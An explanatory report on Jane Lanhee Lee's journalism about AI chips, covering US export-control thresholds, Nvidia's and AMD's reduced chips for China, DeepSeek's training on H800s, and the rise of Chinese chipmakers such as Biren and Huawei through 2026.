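# Jane Lanhee Lee's reporting on AI chips, export controls and China

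## Jane Lanhee Lee's career and the subject of the reporting

Jane Lanhee Lee is a technology reporter who covered computing for the news agency Reuters from the San Francisco Bay Area and began writing for Bloomberg in 2023. Much of Lee's work since 2022 concerns the chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence, the American rules on selling them to China, and the firms that have had to work around the rules or do without the chips.

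According to *Jane Lee, Reuters*, a 2023 biography from the chip industry trade association SEMI, Lee had by then reported from South Korea, China and the United States for 25 years. She had worked for Reuters, Dow Jones Newswires, The Wall Street Journal, Forbes and the Associated Press. She is a native speaker of English and Korean and is fluent in Mandarin and French.

Lee covered a wider range of subjects before her beat narrowed to chips by the middle of 2022. The older bylines on her Japan Times author page, *Jane Lanhee Lee*, include stories on South Korea's coronavirus tests in 2020 and the January 2022 fraud verdict against Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing startup Theranos. iTnews Asia's *Jane Lanhee Lee* lists eleven stories from May to November 2022, all about chips or the companies that make them. One covers the A800, a processor that the chip designer Nvidia had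 adapted for China to satisfy new American rules.

Bylines also place Lee's move from Reuters to Bloomberg within a period of about two months. Lee's last Reuters story, published in July 2023, is an investigation into chiplets, small chips that manufacturers package together to work as one larger chip. On September 20, The Japan Times (2023) ran a story about the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's plants in Arizona, which the newer entries on The Japan Times' *Jane Lanhee Lee* credit to Lee. The story's opening is nearly identical to that of Bloomberg's *TSMC and Arizona Discussing Advanced Chip Packaging Investment* (2023), published the day before. Lee had therefore probably changed employers by then, though the first byline that explicitly names Bloomberg, on Fortune's *Jane Lanhee Lee*, is from November 12.

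The latest known story under Lee's name, from December 2025, covered a data breach at Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer. Fortune's list was still online in November 2026 but had nothing from that year. Lee's current position is unclear.

### Reading the bylines

News agencies sell their stories to other outlets, which shorten them, retitle them and sometimes drop the reporter's name. The byline on the Arizona story is only "Bloomberg News" in Bloomberg's own copy, but Lee in the Japanese paper. Bloomberg's *South Korea police raid Coupang HQ over historic data breach* (2025), which appears to be the Coupang story, is on China Daily's Hong Kong site with no reporter credited. A search for Lee's name will therefore miss some of the work.

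Stories that do carry Lee's name often credit other reporters too. Six of the ten stories on Fortune's page list at least one other reporter, and a roundup of the 2025 Computex trade show on NDTV's *Jane Lanhee Lee Bloomberg* lists four names in all. Readers can't tell from a shared byline which reporter found what.

Many of the stories are also short. Some record a company's results on the day it announced them, such as the 39 percent rise in quarterly revenue that TSMC announced in October 2024. Others follow up on someone else's findings. In October 2023 a Bloomberg News report identified four Taiwanese firms working on chip plants in China backed by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. A Japan Times (2023) story listed under Lee then reported that Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, had told lawmakers the ministry would investigate whether the firms had violated American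 sanctions. That story is good evidence of what the minister promised, but the earlier report is the source for what the firms had done.

The rest of this report relies mostly on Lee's longer pieces, which are fewer than the short ones and draw on interviews and documents. They contain many strong opinions about export controls, all from the people Lee interviewed. Lee writes news, and quoting an opinion doesn't mean she shares it.

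### What an AI chip does

An AI model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To train a language model, a computer has it predict the next fragment of a text, measures the error, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another, so a machine can do many at once. An ordinary processor has at most a few dozen versatile cores, or somewhat more in a server. An AI chip has thousands of simple arithmetic units that perform the same operation on different numbers. It is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens.

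One such chip is still far too slow to train a large model by itself. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take around 500 years to do this, and 10,000 of them would take 18 days if they divided the work perfectly.

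The chips cannot divide the work perfectly because they have to keep exchanging data. Each chip calculates corrections to the parameters from its share of the text, and the chips must combine those corrections before the next round begins. How long this takes depends on the chip-to-chip transfer rate, which is the speed, in gigabytes per second, at which one chip can send data to others working on the same task.

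Two chips that do arithmetic equally fast can take very different times to train a large model if they transfer data at different speeds. As a rough illustration, suppose the 18-day run consists of 940,000 rounds, with about 1.7 seconds of arithmetic in each. If every chip must also send two bytes per parameter, or 140 gigabytes, at 100 gigabytes per second, each round takes 1.4 seconds longer and the run takes 33 days. At 50 gigabytes per second, it takes 49 days. Engineers do much better than this in practice by splitting the model between chips and sending data while the arithmetic is still going on, but training time still depends partly on the transfer rate.

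### Why governments reach for chips

Compute governance means steering who can develop AI, and how, through control of the chips and data centers it needs. Chips are easier to control than algorithms, researchers or data. An algorithm can be emailed across a border, researchers can change jobs, and datasets can be copied without loss. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies produce the most advanced ones. Nvidia designs the AI chips in greatest demand, and TSMC makes them. Even capacity for packaging, the last stage of production, was scarce in 2023. The Arizona story described this step, which encases chips and connects them to the rest of the device, as a bottleneck for Nvidia's AI processors.

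American export controls require a license to send listed goods or technology to certain destinations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which restricts exports based on who receives them. Anyone who wants to send controlled goods to a foreign organization on the list needs a license, which BIS usually refuses. BIS added Huawei to the list in May 2019.

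A Chinese investor who buys into an American chip startup may also gain access to its technology without importing anything. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for such risks to national security. In 2018 Congress used the annual defense act to extend the committee's authority to some minority stakes. The act also gave export controls a new legal basis, and its section on telecommunications equipment caused the trouble on American campuses that Lee reported a few months later.

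### Universities and Huawei

Somerville and Lee (2019) reported in *U.S. universities unplug from China's Huawei under pressure from Trump* that leading universities were removing equipment made by Huawei and other Chinese companies to avoid losing federal money. The University of California at Berkeley had taken out a Huawei video-conferencing system. The Irvine campus was replacing five pieces of audio-video equipment. Stanford had searched its campus and found nothing it needed to remove.

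According to Brown University's compliance guidance, Section 889 of the act bars federal agencies from awarding contracts or grants to universities that use covered equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system. Universities had until August 2020 to comply. The University of California had a lot to lose. It received $9.8 billion in federal money in 2016–17, including nearly $3 billion for research, which paid for about half of all its research.

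Somerville and Lee also found that universities went well beyond what the law required. UC San Diego stopped accepting funds from Huawei, or signing agreements with it, for at least six months, according to an internal memo that Reuters obtained. A spokeswoman said this was out of "an abundance of caution". Berkeley, which had at least five research initiatives with Huawei, including one on AI, said officially that nothing would change, since it published its findings openly. But a person with knowledge of the matter told Somerville and Lee that relations had "cooled" and that some researchers were dropping their agreements to avoid scrutiny. This claim rests on that one anonymous source, though it is consistent with what other universities did publicly. Stanford had announced a moratorium on new gifts and engagements from Huawei in December 2018, as the Los Angeles Times' *Major U.S. research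 universities are cutting ties with Chinese telecom giant Huawei* (2019) recounts. UC Riverside warned its staff, in guidance apparently from the same year, that the government could put Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese equipment maker, on a restricted list at any time.

This rule needed little enforcement. The universities had a great deal to lose, and the banned boxes were labeled with their maker's name and kept in meeting rooms, where a compliance officer could check for them.

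### A two-dollar chip in a Russian drone

Three years later Lee wrote about a case with none of those advantages. By April 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States and its allies had barred the sale of even some very basic chips to prohibited Russian buyers. In *The chip challenge*, Lee (2022) asked whether chipmakers had any idea where such chips went.

The central example is Marvell, a Silicon Valley chipmaker. Conflict Armament Research, a group with European Union and German funding that examines weapons, had found a Marvell chip in a Russian surveillance drone recovered in Lithuania in 2016. Marvell tried to work out how it got there. The chip cost less than $2. Marvell had shipped it in 2009 to a distributor in Asia, the distributor had sold it to another Asian broker, and the broker had since gone out of business. "We couldn't trace it any further,"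 said Chris Koopmans, the chief operations officer. (A copy of the story, BusinessLIVE's *Western technology found in Russian weapons of war* (2022), promotes Koopmans to chief executive, which is a reason to prefer the fuller Reuters text.)

The difficulty of tracking chips seems to be industry-wide. Dan Hutcheson, an economist at the research firm TechInsights, expected the industry to ship 578 billion chips in 2022, 64 percent of them "commodity" chips. That is about 370 billion cheap parts, many of which pass through several resellers before anyone puts them into a product. Before the sanctions, Russia accounted for less than 0.1 percent of world chip purchases. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the trade to the drug business, with its middlemen and money laundering. He thought the sanctions were meant to disrupt Russia's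 supply chain, which didn't require tracking every chip.

The difficulty applies to any rule about who may have a chip. Such a rule binds the first seller, who knows the first buyer. After that, knowledge of who has the chip is spread among companies with no particular reason to keep it, and in Marvell's case one of those companies no longer existed. The law is strictest for the most sensitive products. Daniel Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Lee that a company selling chips covered by the American arms-trade regulations, which apply to military goods, can be liable if the chips end up with a banned buyer. Commercial AI chips come under the BIS rules instead.

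Chips are also often recovered long after they were made. Tiffany Scurry, chief compliance officer of the chipmaker AMD, told a congressional panel in September 2024 how the company traces a chip found in wreckage. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Chipmakers Say They’re Improving Their Ability to Review Products* (2024), staff study photographs of the chip, then look up manufacturing dates and shipment records. AMD had received "dozens and dozens" of these requests. Scurry also testified that the AMD chips in Russian weapons were typically between five and 15 years old, according to Defense One (2024). If so, many of them were made long before the 2022 sanctions, as Marvell's certainly were, and finding them in a missile does not prove that the sanctions failed.

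The Institute for Science and International Security's *Action from Semiconductor Companies is Long Overdue*, also from September 2024, cites trade data showing that $1.5 billion of integrated circuits went from China to Russia in the 20 months to the end of 2023, with the flow rising during 2023. The total may include Chinese-made chips as well as Western ones, but it is hard to attribute to old stock. At a February 2024 hearing that Karen Freifeld covered for Reuters, Senator Richard Blumenthal told chipmakers that they could trace their parts well enough "to do something more". The companies replied in September that they obeyed the law and made too many parts to follow each one after sale. These positions are compatible, because a firm that cannot follow a part through three brokers can still answer a trace request promptly. A report that Defense One quotes found the responses of Intel,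 Texas Instruments and Analog Devices "delayed, nonresponsive, or nonexistent".

This seems to apply less to AI chips than one might fear. The 2022 story noted that makers sell the sophisticated chips for supercomputers directly to companies. There are also far fewer of these chips, and they cost far more. An identity feature that added 20 cents to each chip would raise the price of Marvell's by at least a tenth, but would be a negligible addition to a processor that sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

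Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, suggested to Reuters that every high-end processor carry a pair of cryptographic keys and work only once it has been authenticated. The chip would sign messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could verify which chip had signed them. This seems technically reasonable. Michael Ford of Aegis Software, who was working on supply-chain standards, told Lee that the necessary technology already existed in other applications and lacked only a "catalyst". But a signature can't show where a chip is or who is using it, and selling chips directly doesn't stop the first buyer from reselling them.

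Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations called the Commerce Department's efforts to keep advanced chips from China and Russia "inadequate" and said they needed more funding. The same day, Senator Blumenthal wrote to the commerce secretary about news reports that the Russian military was still getting Texas Instruments parts through front companies in Hong Kong.

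## Nvidia's and AMD's reduced chips for China

In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the Commerce Department had put their most advanced AI chips under export control. Nvidia could no longer freely sell China the A100, a data center processor, or the newer H100. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the general rule on October 7. About a month later, Chinese companies were advertising a substitute chip.

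### The A800

In November 2022, Lee reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* that at least two major Chinese server makers, including Inspur and H3C, had products with a new chip, the A800, on their websites. One of those products had previously featured the A100. A distributor, OmniSky, had posted specifications that gave the A800 a chip-to-chip transfer rate of 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100.

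Nvidia confirmed the chip when Reuters asked. A spokesperson said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter as an alternative to the A100 for Chinese customers, and that it met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department. Its third quarter ended in October, so production began no more than a few weeks after the rule. Nvidia presumably knew roughly where the limits would be from the August notice.

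The reporting is well supported, since anyone could check the web pages and the company admitted the main point. The 400 figure came from a distributor, but the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the same one. Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 looked like "a repackaged A100". He was going by specifications Reuters had shown him, so his opinion isn't separate confirmation. Nvidia had a clear motive, since it had said the limits could affect about $400 million of sales to China in a single quarter.

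### The October 2022 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license for a chip only if it met two conditions at once:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips, leaving aside ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This counts traffic in both directions.
- Its computing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

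Speed is multiplied by bit length because chips can work faster on less precise numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

Nvidia's specifications for the A100 list 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above one limit, and its transfer rate is exactly at the other. Officials had probably written the test with this chip in mind. Because the rule required both conditions, Nvidia only had to get below one of them. At 400 gigabytes per second the A800 was outside the rule, however fast its arithmetic. (On paper, slowing the A100's arithmetic by 4 percent would have worked too.)

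The rule also covered any chip "programmable to have" the higher rate, so limiting a chip with software that customers could remove would not have exempted it. This explains the spokesperson's remark about programming.

### What a slower link costs

A group of chips moving 1,200 gigabytes through one of these links would need 2 seconds at 600 gigabytes per second and 3 seconds, or 50% longer, at 400.

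Training slows by much less, because the chips spend only part of their time on transfers. If each round of training has 8 seconds of arithmetic followed by a 2-second transfer, the slower link lengthens the round from 10 seconds to 11, or by 10 percent. If the transfer overlaps with the arithmetic, the slower link may not lengthen the round at all. The reduced link also connects only chips in the same server or closely coupled group. Data going further passes through even slower network equipment, which Nvidia's change to the A800 did not affect.

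Lam called the cut a clear downgrade for a data center in which thousands of chips work together. The cut does reduce performance, but how much depends on how well the engineers arrange the work.

### The H800

Nvidia also made a reduced version of its next flagship chip, the H100, for China. In March 2023 Nellis and Lee reported that the company had confirmed this version, called the H800, and that the cloud computing units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using it. Nvidia declined to say how the two chips differed, but an unnamed source in the Chinese chip industry said the main change was a lower transfer rate, about half the H100's.

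The Congressional Research Service says the data transfer rate of both chips for China was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The starting figure must be wrong for the H800, since Nvidia lists the H100 at 900. A cut from 900 to 400 would fit the source's "about half" reasonably well.

The H800 exposed a bigger weakness in the rule than the A800 had. The rule set no limit on computing power for chips with slow enough links. Nvidia lists the H100 at about 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of around 15,800. To get under 4,800 by slowing the arithmetic, Nvidia would have had to cut the chip's computing speed by more than two-thirds. Reducing the transfer rate avoided that. If the source was right about what had changed, Chinese companies could buy a chip without a license that calculated three times as fast as the A100, which did require one.

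The three buyers also rent out computing power. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that young Chinese startups building language models could look forward to "excellent cloud capabilities" from these companies, according to Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

### The October 2023 rule

BIS closed the gap a year after the first rule. The new rule removed the transfer rate as a test for restricted chips, the National Law Review explained, and a score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip. The A800 and H800 both exceeded that score, so they now needed a license. BIS said it had to expand the controls because chips below the old limits were still useful for training, Export Compliance Daily reported.

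In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), however, the Bureau of Industry and Security replied to a comment about the transfer rate by writing that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the thresholds that Export Compliance Daily listed contain no transfer rate, and the A800 would have remained exempt if the rule had kept the old condition.

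BIS also added a measure called performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. If only the total score were limited, a company could sell several small chips, each under the limit, that together did the work of a large one. The strictest category therefore included chips with scores as low as 1,600 if their density was at least 5.92. A second category began at a score of 2,400 for less dense chips, or 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2.

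In November 2023 Nvidia announced three more chips for China, again designed to fit the rules. The most important was the H20, a modified H100. This time Nvidia left the links unchanged and cut the arithmetic speed to a reported 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits. That gives a score of 2,368, just under 2,400, and because the chip is as large as the H100, its density stays below 3.2. The table shows how each chip fared under the two rules as BIS first wrote them.

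| Chip | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Computing score | License needed, 2022 rule | License needed, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | about 15,800 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 400 | about 15,800 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 900 | about 2,370 | No | No |

Nvidia's shares fell 4.7 percent on the day of the announcement. But the company told investors it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results because demand elsewhere was so strong (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

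### AMD's MI309

AMD had less to lose in China than Nvidia and moved more slowly. When the first controls arrived in 2022, AMD said it did not expect a material impact. In December 2023 it launched the MI300 line to compete with Nvidia's AI chips, and it then tried to sell a weaker version to China. *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* (Lee and Hawkins, 2024) reports that AMD hoped for the Commerce Department's approval, but officials told the company that the chip, which people familiar with the matter called the MI309, was still too powerful to sell without a license.

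The evidence about AMD's MI309 is thinner than the evidence about Nvidia's chips. The whole account comes from people who asked not to be named. AMD had no immediate comment, and BIS declined to comment. Lee and Hawkins could not establish who the Chinese customer was or whether AMD would apply for a license. They gave no specifications for the chip, so readers cannot calculate which limit it exceeded.

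Nvidia had designed the A800 to pass a numerical test, whereas AMD had to ask for approval. This may have been because the 2023 rule created a procedure for some chips in the less strict category, under which the exporter notified BIS before shipping to China and BIS decided whether to require a license. Lee and Hawkins do not mention this procedure. Either way, needing a license was a serious obstacle, because the rule required officials to presume that they should refuse most applications for China.

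### DeepSeek and the H800

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed that a capable developer could train a large language model on reduced chips. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training one on 2,048 H800s. The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if all the chips ran continuously.

To manage communication between chips, DeepSeek's engineers scheduled data transfers to overlap with arithmetic and limited how many servers could process each fragment of text. They also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling transfers, which left about 15 percent fewer for calculations.

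The export rule does not explain all of that. DeepSeek reported that its links within a server carried about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, while the network between servers carried 50. The network was the tighter constraint, and a cluster of H100s with the same network would have had it too. Nvidia's reduction probably made DeepSeek's training somewhat less efficient and took up a good deal of engineering time. It did not prevent the company from training a strong model, but nobody can measure the loss without a matching run on H100s.

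DeepSeek's success is therefore good evidence that the 2022 rule was too weak. It is much less useful for judging the 2023 rule, because Nvidia could sell H800s to China without a license until that rule took effect.

Supporters reply that the controls take years to have much effect. Chips already in China keep working after a ban, and companies buy extra when they expect one. By March 2024, Lee and Hawkins noted, Tencent and Baidu had said they had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep improving their chatbots for another year or two. Supporters argue that the effect grows as those chips age and competitors elsewhere buy newer ones.

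Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told a Senate subcommittee that without export controls China might well have built the first cluster of a million AI chips. *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him at length. Allen cited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips. Liang said this only months before his company released DeepSeek-V3, so a developer can succeed with reduced chips and still feel the shortage. Allen's claim about the million-chip cluster is speculation, and Albergotti takes nearly the opposite view of the timing, arguing that controls help in the short term but do little in the long term because China is determined to become self-sufficient.

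A long period under stable rules would help settle this, but there hasn't been one because Washington began approving stronger chips for China in 2025.

### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China. In August BIS approved the H20 and AMD's MI308, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports and that a separate law bars BIS from charging for licenses. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying the H20.

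In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. The H200 combines the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so its computing score is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. The government set up its 25 percent as a tariff on chips passing through the United States from Taiwan to China, which may be a way around the ban on export taxes.

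A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number Nvidia and AMD had requested. But Li reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) that deliveries were still negligible in July.

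Nvidia finally sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. It gave no reason, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. By then Beijing was holding up more of these chips than US licensing was letting through in practice.

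Washington was meanwhile tightening the rules on chips outside China. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that it would enforce license requirements on advanced chips for any company headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as Malaysia. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments* described this as closing a potential loophole that the department had created a year earlier. One industry source estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through it. If that single anonymous estimate is even roughly right, the loophole mattered far more than the difference between an H100 and an H800, because these were Nvidia's newest processors at full strength, and DeepSeek had needed only 2,048 reduced ones.

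A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on such remote access that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides computing power above a total score of 12 million to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do this have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers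 there might pass them on.

A score of 12 million equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would score around 32 million, so the limit would apply even to a cluster well under half that size. BIS adds together data centers that operate as a linked whole. A customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power at several unconnected sites, but training one model across them would be difficult because the chips would need to exchange data quickly.

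Officials and lawmakers disagree about whether this is enough. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had published figures on approved licenses the day before. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) notes that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. BIS answered that applicants had to meet significant extra security requirements, and Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal.

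The H200 is more powerful than the word "older" suggests, with a computing score more than three times 4,800, the level at which the 2023 rule put a chip in the strictest category regardless of its density. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that senators have proposed bills that would let Congress review licenses for AI chips, have the Commerce Department track the chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The House has already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would put that power in a statute rather than a rule that a later administration could withdraw.

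## China's own AI chips: Biren, chiplets and RISC-V

The controls that led Nvidia to design weaker chips for China also gave Chinese chip designers a chance to win its customers. *Analysis-U.S. ban on Nvidia, AMD chips seen boosting Chinese rivals* (Lee and Nellis, 2022), published in September 2022, about a week after the first restrictions became public, reported that executives and analysts expected the ban to create business for Chinese startups. It eventually did, but Huawei, which the article did not mention, gained the most.

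### The case for Biren

Shanghai-based Biren had the best evidence behind it of the startups. Its founders included alumni of Alibaba and Nvidia, and its new chip was the BR100. That week MLCommons, an independent group that compares the speed of AI computers, published results that supported Biren's claim to have beaten one of the banned American chips. David Kanter, a founder of MLCommons, called the performance "pretty impressive" and said the tests broadly represented image and language processing.

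Lee and Nellis gave no scores, and that round of tests covered inference, which means running a finished model. It did not cover training, where many chips have to work together, or the high-precision simulations for designing nuclear weapons that worried American officials. (Biren said it had no plans to sell to the military.) Still, an outside test is better evidence than Biren's own claim that the BR100's peak performance was three times that of equivalent products. The Korea Times' *US sanctions on Biren and Moore Threads strike strong blow* repeats that claim, but peak figures describe what a chip could do under ideal conditions.

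Lee and Nellis named seven of Biren's rivals, including Cambricon, Moore Threads, Denglin and Alibaba's chip unit, and cited data from the research firm PitchBook showing that the top startups had raised $2.5 billion in recent years. Nvidia spent about twice as much on research and development in its 2022 financial year alone. Some of the startups' investors had American connections. Hillhouse Capital managed funds for several US pension plans and Yale University, and the Chinese arms of the venture capital firms Sequoia and Lightspeed had also invested. Matt Ocko of DCVC, a venture firm that backs suppliers to American defense and intelligence agencies, told Lee and Nellis that this was "not acceptable".

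Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist who helps run the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, pointed to a precedent. In 2015, the United States stopped Intel from supplying certain Chinese supercomputing centers. "The result was that China designed its chips for its supercomputers," he said. The precedent is strong, because a Chinese machine with Chinese processors topped the ranking in 2016.

But a national supercomputing center can adopt a new processor more easily than most customers, because it runs a limited set of programs, the state pays for it, and its staff can rewrite the programs. A cloud company rents its chips to thousands of developers, who expect their existing programs to work and have mostly written them for Nvidia's chips.

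Several analysts and American chip executives told Lee and Nellis that a fast chip would not be enough. CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, includes ready-made routines for the calculations that AI programs use most, which engineers have tuned and debugged over many years. A rival has to write its own version of each routine and persuade developers to trust it. If one routine is missing or slow, a whole training run may fail or run very slowly, however high the chip's rated speed. Paul Triolo of the strategy firm Albright Stonebridge said that the new Chinese companies would have to prove they were reliable, keep improving their hardware, and then offer "a compelling software ecosystem".

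### Biren loses its manufacturer

The article did not discuss what turned out to be Biren's most immediate problem, which was that it had no factory and relied on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips. The American rule of October 2022 also applied to advanced chips that foreign factories used American technology to make for Chinese customers. Biren studied the rule and concluded that it could keep using TSMC, according to The Star's *Chinese chip startup shows key gap in Biden export curbs*. But before the end of the month, Bloomberg reported that TSMC had suspended its work for Biren to comply with the American regulations.

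A year later BIS put Biren, Moore Threads and several of their subsidiaries on the Entity List, which threatened their access to advanced factories and to American chip design software. Biren said it would appeal and called on the US government to "re-examine" the decision.

So the United States had first given Biren a market and then made it very hard for the company to supply it. Biren's revenue in the first half of 2025, nearly three years after the MLCommons result, was less than $9 million. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* puts revenue at $154 million for all of 2025 and $184 million for the first half of 2026, when the company still lost $56 million. Blackwood (2026) points out in *Biren revenue surges nearly 2,000%* that the growth rate is so high mainly because Biren started from almost nothing. The research firm TrendForce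 estimated Biren's share of the Chinese market in 2025 at below 3 percent.

Biren has found investors more easily than customers. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and by July was seeking another $900 million, mostly to bring its next generation of chips to market (Cao, 2026, *China’s Biren seeks US$900m to fund GPU push and challenge Nvidia*). Other startups from the 2022 article have also survived. Moore Threads more than doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026, to about $258 million, and almost broke even (Li, 2026, *Moore Threads eyes HK listing after 147% revenue surge, AI GPU expansion*). Denglin raised HK$1.41 billion, or about $180 million, when it went public in November (TechNode, 2026, *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO*).

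### Huawei and Beijing's own ban

Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and lost TSMC as a supplier long before Biren did. It now sells far more AI chips than any of the startups. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) summarizes estimates by the research firm IDC, which Reuters had obtained. Huawei shipped an estimated 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 percent. Alibaba's chip unit had 7 percent of the market and Cambricon 5 percent, so two of the companies that Lee and Nellis named were among the next largest.

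IDC's figure for Nvidia is puzzling because deliveries of the H200 to China were still negligible in July. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included the most advanced chips, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026) notes. The total may include weaker models, or chips that reached China through resellers. Nvidia itself put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero in late 2025, down from 95 percent in 2022. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in September 2026 that its Ascend AI chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The sources agree that Nvidia has lost a great deal of market share in China, but they do not establish how much.

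American policy is only part of the reason. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters's two anonymous sources did not say which agency had issued the order and were unsure whether it applied nationwide. If it did, the effect would be very large, since most Chinese data centers have received some state money.

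In 2022, executives and analysts expected Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips because they could not get American ones. But by the time Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, Beijing was steering companies toward domestic chips, according to AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Some of Huawei's and Biren's sales therefore come from Chinese protection. The effect of that protection is hard to separate from the effect of the American controls, because the controls gave Beijing a good reason to stop relying on American suppliers.

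The objection about software has held up fairly well. Reuters found in 2025 that developers were still reluctant to switch from Nvidia's software, even though some Chinese chips rivaled Nvidia's. Chinese companies have worked on this. Biren's software now supports PyTorch, the toolkit most researchers use to write AI programs, along with popular Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Customers who cannot buy Nvidia's chips will also put up with a lot of inconvenience. Li (2026) reported in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, that Nvidia has kept its lead longest in the most demanding work.

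Manufacturing is now probably the tighter limit. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported in late November that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, was running at 98 percent of capacity, and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips. SMIC cannot easily expand its advanced production because American sanctions restrict the equipment it can buy.

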